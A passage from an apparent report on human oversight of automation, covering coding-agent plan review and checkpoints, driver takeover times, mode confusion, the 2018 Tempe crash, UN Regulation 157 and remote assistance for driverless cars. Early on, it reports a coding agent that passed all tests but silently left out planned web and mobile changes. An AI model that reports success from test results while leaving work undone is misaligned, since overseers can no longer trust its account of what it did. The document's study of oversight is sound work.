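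The developers rarely monitored agents live. They learned most of what they knew about the work either before it began, when they could only project what the agent would do, or after it ended, when correcting a mistake meant redoing work. This did little harm because they gave agents small tasks that the agents finished quickly. In a job lasting all afternoon, a developer with the same habits would not know the agent's current state for hours.

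The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Several assumed the agent had followed the plan, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They tended to trust the agent where they knew least. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

### Plans, summaries and checkpoints

Among the common ways to keep a person informed, plan approval has the best evidence, and that evidence is mixed. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it. *Waypoint* also cites an earlier system in which engineers approved 82 percent of the plans, but that figure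 alone can't show whether the plans were good or the engineers weren't reading them.

Their own system, Waypoint, makes plans easier to question. It marks the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, highlights important decisions, and lets the developer comment on any part. Sixteen developers each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

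| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Requests about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers felt more in control with Waypoint, and so were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a quiz about the project and their plan. With only three questions and 16 people, the quiz could easily have missed a modest gain in understanding. The agents' better follow-through may have come not from the review but from Waypoint's instructions to check each item in the plan and record the evidence. Six of the seven requests missed in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in stages.

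An approved plan is a poor record of what the agent did. In one ordinary run, the agent passed all the researchers' tests but stopped after the server-side work, leaving out the planned web and mobile changes. A progress summary that reported only the test results would have been accurate but misleading.

The evidence for summaries is much weaker. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they "eyeball" summaries, and one developer judged an agent's work by whether it matched the agent's own stated reasoning. Neither team tested whether readers notice when a summary is wrong or leaves something out. A returning developer would probably get more from a short list of what the agent assumed, changed and left unfinished, with links to the evidence, but that also needs testing.

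Checkpoints, where the agent stops for an answer, can catch a misunderstanding before the work is finished, and the evidence on timing supports having one early. In the conversations behind the freelance jobs that Li and colleagues used, 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter. But early questions can't cover everything. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the written request.

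Frequent checkpoints can take more of the developer's time than they save of the agent's. Suppose a six-hour job has a 30 percent chance of a misunderstanding, which is equally likely to begin at any moment. Without checkpoints, the agent wastes an average of 0.3 × 3 hours, or 54 minutes. One checkpoint halfway cuts this to 27 minutes, and five hourly ones cut it to 9. If each checkpoint takes ten minutes of the developer's time, one saves 27 minutes of the agent's time and uses 10 of the developer's, while five save 45 and use 50. Extra checkpoints make sense mainly before steps that are hard to undo, where a mistake does much more harm than wasting time.

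The calculation also assumes that the developer catches the misunderstanding at every stop. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

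## Handing control back to a person

A coding agent that needs an answer can usually wait for one, but a car that can't handle the road ahead may need its driver to take the wheel within seconds. The car alerts the driver by issuing a takeover request.

The car industry has its own scale of automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, conditional automation, the driver may do other things until the car signals the driver to take over.

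### From the request to the response

Suppose a car is driving itself along a highway when its camera loses the lane markings. The software detects that the image is too poor to steer by and sounds a tone. The driver looks up, puts down a phone and takes the wheel, then has to find the surrounding cars (perception), work out that roadworks have shifted the lanes (comprehension) and estimate whether a van coming up on the left will soon be alongside (projection). Only then can the driver sensibly choose between braking and changing lanes.

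When a car hands back control, most drivers have their hands on the wheel long before they understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people grasp a traffic scene. They also cite a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues that timed drivers' first movements after a takeover request. The two experiments give a rough timetable for how drivers resume control.

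| Time | What the driver has done | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Looked away from the other task | Gold and colleagues |
| 1.5 s | Put their hands on the wheel | Gold and colleagues |
| About 3 s | Checked a mirror | Gold and colleagues |
| 7 to 12 s | Learned how many cars are nearby and where they are | Lu and colleagues |
| 20 s or more | Learned which cars are faster or slower | Lu and colleagues |

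Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane highway seen from the middle lane, with four or six other cars. After each video, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed. Their counts of the cars stopped improving significantly after 7 seconds and their placements after 12, but their judgments of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

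A driver taking back control can grip the wheel in one practiced movement, whatever the traffic is doing. Finding the other cars takes several glances at the road and the mirrors. Judging their speed takes longer still, because the driver has to find each car first and then watch it for more than a single glance. If a car 60 meters behind is gaining at 2.5 meters per second, the gap shrinks by only 4 percent in the first second. Until drivers know a car's speed, they can't project where it will be.

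People were poor judges of whether they had seen enough of a video. Those who said it was too short placed the cars no less accurately than the others. A driver's feeling of being ready is therefore weak evidence of awareness.

These times are probably too short for real takeovers. The participants were young people at an engineering university who watched attentively and knew a test was coming. The cars never braked or changed lanes, and participants didn't have to explain what the traffic meant, so the experiment provides little evidence about comprehension. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a test closer to driving, in which people in a simulator resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, these people needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as people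 who had been driving all along.

### Takeover times

Most researchers have measured how quickly drivers first act when an automated car hands back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time from the takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

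The table shows how the average changed when researchers varied one condition within an experiment. The figures for closed eyes, other traffic and sound each come from five or fewer experiments.

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
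| Looking at something that isn't handheld | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

Drivers take longer to resume control when they are given more time, probably because they check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. A short takeover time is therefore a poor design goal. Some of the fastest responses were also dangerous, with violent braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues recommend using better sensors or messages from other vehicles to give drivers enough time, and keeping drivers from using handheld devices where urgent takeovers are possible.

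The effect of practice suggests that the overall average is too low. In most of the experiments, each participant went through several conditions, whereas a real driver may go months before getting a first takeover request. The averages also leave out people who never responded.

Safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average one, because a system that allowed only the average takeover time would give many drivers too little time. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2 percent of drivers would need more than 7 seconds. EE World, a trade publication, describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent.

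### What drivers do before the request

How much situation awareness a driver has to rebuild when taking back control depends on what they were doing beforehand. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) compared manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control adjusts only the speed, while in highly automated driving the car also steers and the driver can let go of the wheel. Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 percent of the maximum when driving manually, 38.6 percent with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 percent with highly automated driving. They also completed more than two and a half times as many tasks on a screen in the car with highly automated driving as when driving manually.

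Awareness went up or down depending on how drivers used this spare capacity. In a military convoy, drivers told to look for objects such as barrels and cones spotted 47 percent of them when the vehicle followed automatically and 39 percent when they drove themselves. In a simulator experiment where people had other things to look at, they noticed 63 percent of sudden roadside events with automation and 77 percent without it. Left to themselves, many drivers stop watching. In one test-track study, 8 of 30 people fell asleep, even though researchers had told them the steering might fail.

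Warning time made a large difference in emergencies. When the automation failed two seconds before a curve, all five drivers went off the road. In Gold's experiment, distracted drivers who had 5 or 7 seconds of warning steered or braked in time to avoid a stationary object. With 5 seconds, they looked in the mirrors less than with 7, so they probably knew less about the traffic behind them. They were also more likely to brake than to steer around the object.

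With partial automation, the driver still has to supervise. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in mental workload between partially automated and manual driving. But drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation. They glanced more at the instrument panel, perhaps partly to check the automation, but they also glanced more elsewhere.

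Drivers using partial automation also did more unrelated tasks, although this result is less certain. The increase was large in three simulator samples but small and not statistically significant in seven samples from real roads. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the results for unrelated tasks and workload, but not in those for where drivers looked. Partial automation apparently does little to reduce drivers' workload, yet they watch the road less when they use it, which is worrying.

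### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 experiments on takeover time used a real car. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may respond more slowly than they would on a road, or take up a distraction they would otherwise avoid. They also know they are in an experiment, and something usually happens within the hour. An owner whose car has driven the same route without trouble for a year has much less reason to expect a takeover request.

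Most simulators also leave out the forces of a moving car. De Winter and colleagues describe a road study in which drivers valued feeling the car slow down because it drew their attention to a developing problem. In a test-track study, deceleration pushed drivers' feet onto the accelerator in 88 percent of automatic braking events. A simulator that doesn't move would reproduce neither effect.

In nearly all the road studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, an experimenter sat in the car, which probably made drivers behave better than usual. Simulators are still the only safe way to stage an emergency, but they are more reliable for comparing two designs than for determining how many seconds a driver needs to take over.

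### Mode confusion

An operator can watch closely and still be mistaken about what the automation is set to do. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem, called mode confusion, in airline cockpits in the 1990s. The same control can do different things in different modes, so an entry that would be safe in the mode the pilot has in mind can be dangerous in the actual mode. A crash near Strasbourg in 1992 probably began this way. The crew apparently meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent.

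Sarter and Woods pointed out that newer flight computers add a second problem by also changing modes without a command from the pilot, for instance on reaching a set altitude. Pilots then have to notice a change they did not make. In the simulator study where entering a new runway in the flight computer deleted the altitude limits, most pilots noticed too late because they had no reason to look.

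Drivers can have the same trouble during a takeover. Suppose a driver brakes, which switches off the automatic speed control but leaves the automatic steering on. If the driver assumes both are off, they will steer against the automation. If they assume both are still on, they will expect the car to slow down for a truck ahead, and it won't. A takeover request should therefore state which functions the driver now controls, and the display should keep showing this afterward.

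### The collision in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and step in if necessary. In a 2019 report, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

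| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
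| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's past positions to project its path, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. Each change made the pedestrian a new object with no history, which the software treated as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to project a path, it projected her path along the lane. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, a person covers nearly 8 meters, or about two lanes, in 5.6 seconds, so tracking her sideways movement would have revealed the danger much earlier.

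At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it detected that a collision was likely but then held back its response for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were causing unnecessary hard braking. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and alert the operator. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

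The operator had been looking down toward a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The shortest average takeover time in the collection by Zhang and colleagues is 0.69 seconds, more than three times as long. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

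Awareness failed at different levels in the software and the operator. The software perceived an object in good time but did not comprehend what it was, so its projection was wrong until the last moments. The operator did not perceive the pedestrian until it was too late, which ruled out comprehension and projection. For more than four seconds, the car had data about something ahead that the operator needed to know about, but the display and alerts did not convey its significance.

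An alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have given most drivers time to act. But the software had placed the person outside the car's path, so a rule that triggered this alert would also have triggered alerts for countless harmless objects beside the road. Better classification and projection would have helped more, as would braking without the delay. A car at 44 miles per hour that brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 28 meters to stop, so it has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise reach the person. Braking at 1.2 seconds would have been too late to stop short of her, but the car could have hit her at a much lower speed.

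The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings from its cabin cameras. Its safety plan relied on a person watching attentively for hours while almost nothing happened, although research on complacency gave reason to expect that the person's attention would lapse.

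### Comparing the remedies

Longer notice gives drivers time to rebuild their awareness, but it requires the car to detect its limits further ahead. At 80 miles per hour, a car travels more than 700 meters in 20 seconds. A map can show that a highway ends that far ahead, but a camera can't give 20 seconds of notice about a box that has just fallen off a truck. Projecting that far ahead also causes more false alarms. Long notice is therefore best for limits that the car knows about in advance.

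A staged request can use uncertain early information. The car might first display "roadworks possible, please look ahead", then ask the driver to take over only if the problem is confirmed. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second sooner. The main benefit would probably be that drivers have seen more of the situation ahead by the time they take over, which takeover times don't measure. The early message has to be rare enough that drivers still look up when it appears.

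Driver monitoring uses cameras and sensors to check where the driver is looking and whether they are awake. It could have warned the operator in Tempe to look up long before Herzberg reached the road. de Winter and colleagues cite successful tests of systems that warn drivers when they turn to another task. But a camera can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road understands what is happening on it. Some researchers have proposed a readiness test before the car gives up control, such as a few simple responses, although passing it would show that the driver is alert, not that they know about the van on the left.

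Designers can also keep drivers involved by leaving some of the driving to them. Drivers who have to steer can't look away for long, which probably explains why cruise control lowers workload much less than high automation does. But having drivers steer gives up much of what people want from an automated car. Telling them to supervise instead is a weak substitute, given how often they look away under partial automation.

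An automatic safe stop is the only one of these remedies that works if the driver is asleep or ill. The car slows down, turns on its hazard lights and stops, if possible at the side of the road. Stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous, and any safe stop requires enough working sensors and brakes. A safe stop still seems essential for conditional automation, because no realistic period of notice will be long enough for every driver. The other remedies serve to make such stops rare.

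### International rules for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation for highways. Countries agreed on it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 kilometers per hour, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130. The European Union and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and specifies what must happen when the system issues one.

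- The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver, and anything unrelated to driving disappears from its built-in screens.
- The warning becomes more intense after four seconds at the latest.
- If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a safe stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless it has a severe fault.
- During the stop, the car turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 meters per second squared.

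For a foreseeable limit, such as the end of the highway, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before the limit if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver has ten seconds to respond, a car traveling at 130 kilometers per hour covers 361 meters in that time and needs another 163 to stop when braking at 4 meters per second squared, so the request must come at least 524 meters ahead. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself instead of handing control to the driver.

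The car must also monitor the driver, who has to be in the seat with the belt fastened. It must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time and longer than the roughly 7 seconds that, according to Lu, Happee and de Winter, visually distracted drivers need to regain awareness. But it is shorter than the 20 seconds over which people's judgments of speed kept improving. It also doesn't guarantee awareness, because a driver can take over after two seconds. The regulation requires a check that the driver is available and gives them time to respond, but it doesn't require a test of what they know about the traffic.

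### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it may request help from a person in an office. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes over a data link, so any delay or loss of signal is a safety problem. In remote assistance, the car keeps control and sends the person a question, such as whether it may cross a line to pass a parked truck. The person answers or suggests a path, and the car's software carries out the maneuver.

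Remote assistance removes much of the time pressure if the car can stay safe until the assistant responds, but it makes rebuilding awareness harder. A remote assistant starts with no knowledge of the situation and sees only what the cameras send, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone at least knows which road they are on and can feel how fast the car is moving. The car's request for help should therefore include a short replay of what led up to it, along with what the car has detected and what it plans to do.

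A person who answers an agent's request in a hurry can get it wrong. In San Francisco in January 2024, a Waymo taxi entered an intersection on a red light after a remote worker mistakenly told it to go, and a moped rider braked for the taxi and fell. The car could have caught the error by checking the instruction against the signal its sensors detected and requesting confirmation.

One assistant usually serves many cars, which works only if they need help at different times. If 20 cars each need one minute of help an hour, the assistant is busy a third of the time. But if a power cut darkens the traffic lights and all 20 ask at once, the last car waits 19 minutes. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to a surge of requests from Waymo's cars, and some of them blocked traffic while they waited. Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour would be expensive, so the cars need a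 way to get out of the road without waiting for an answer.
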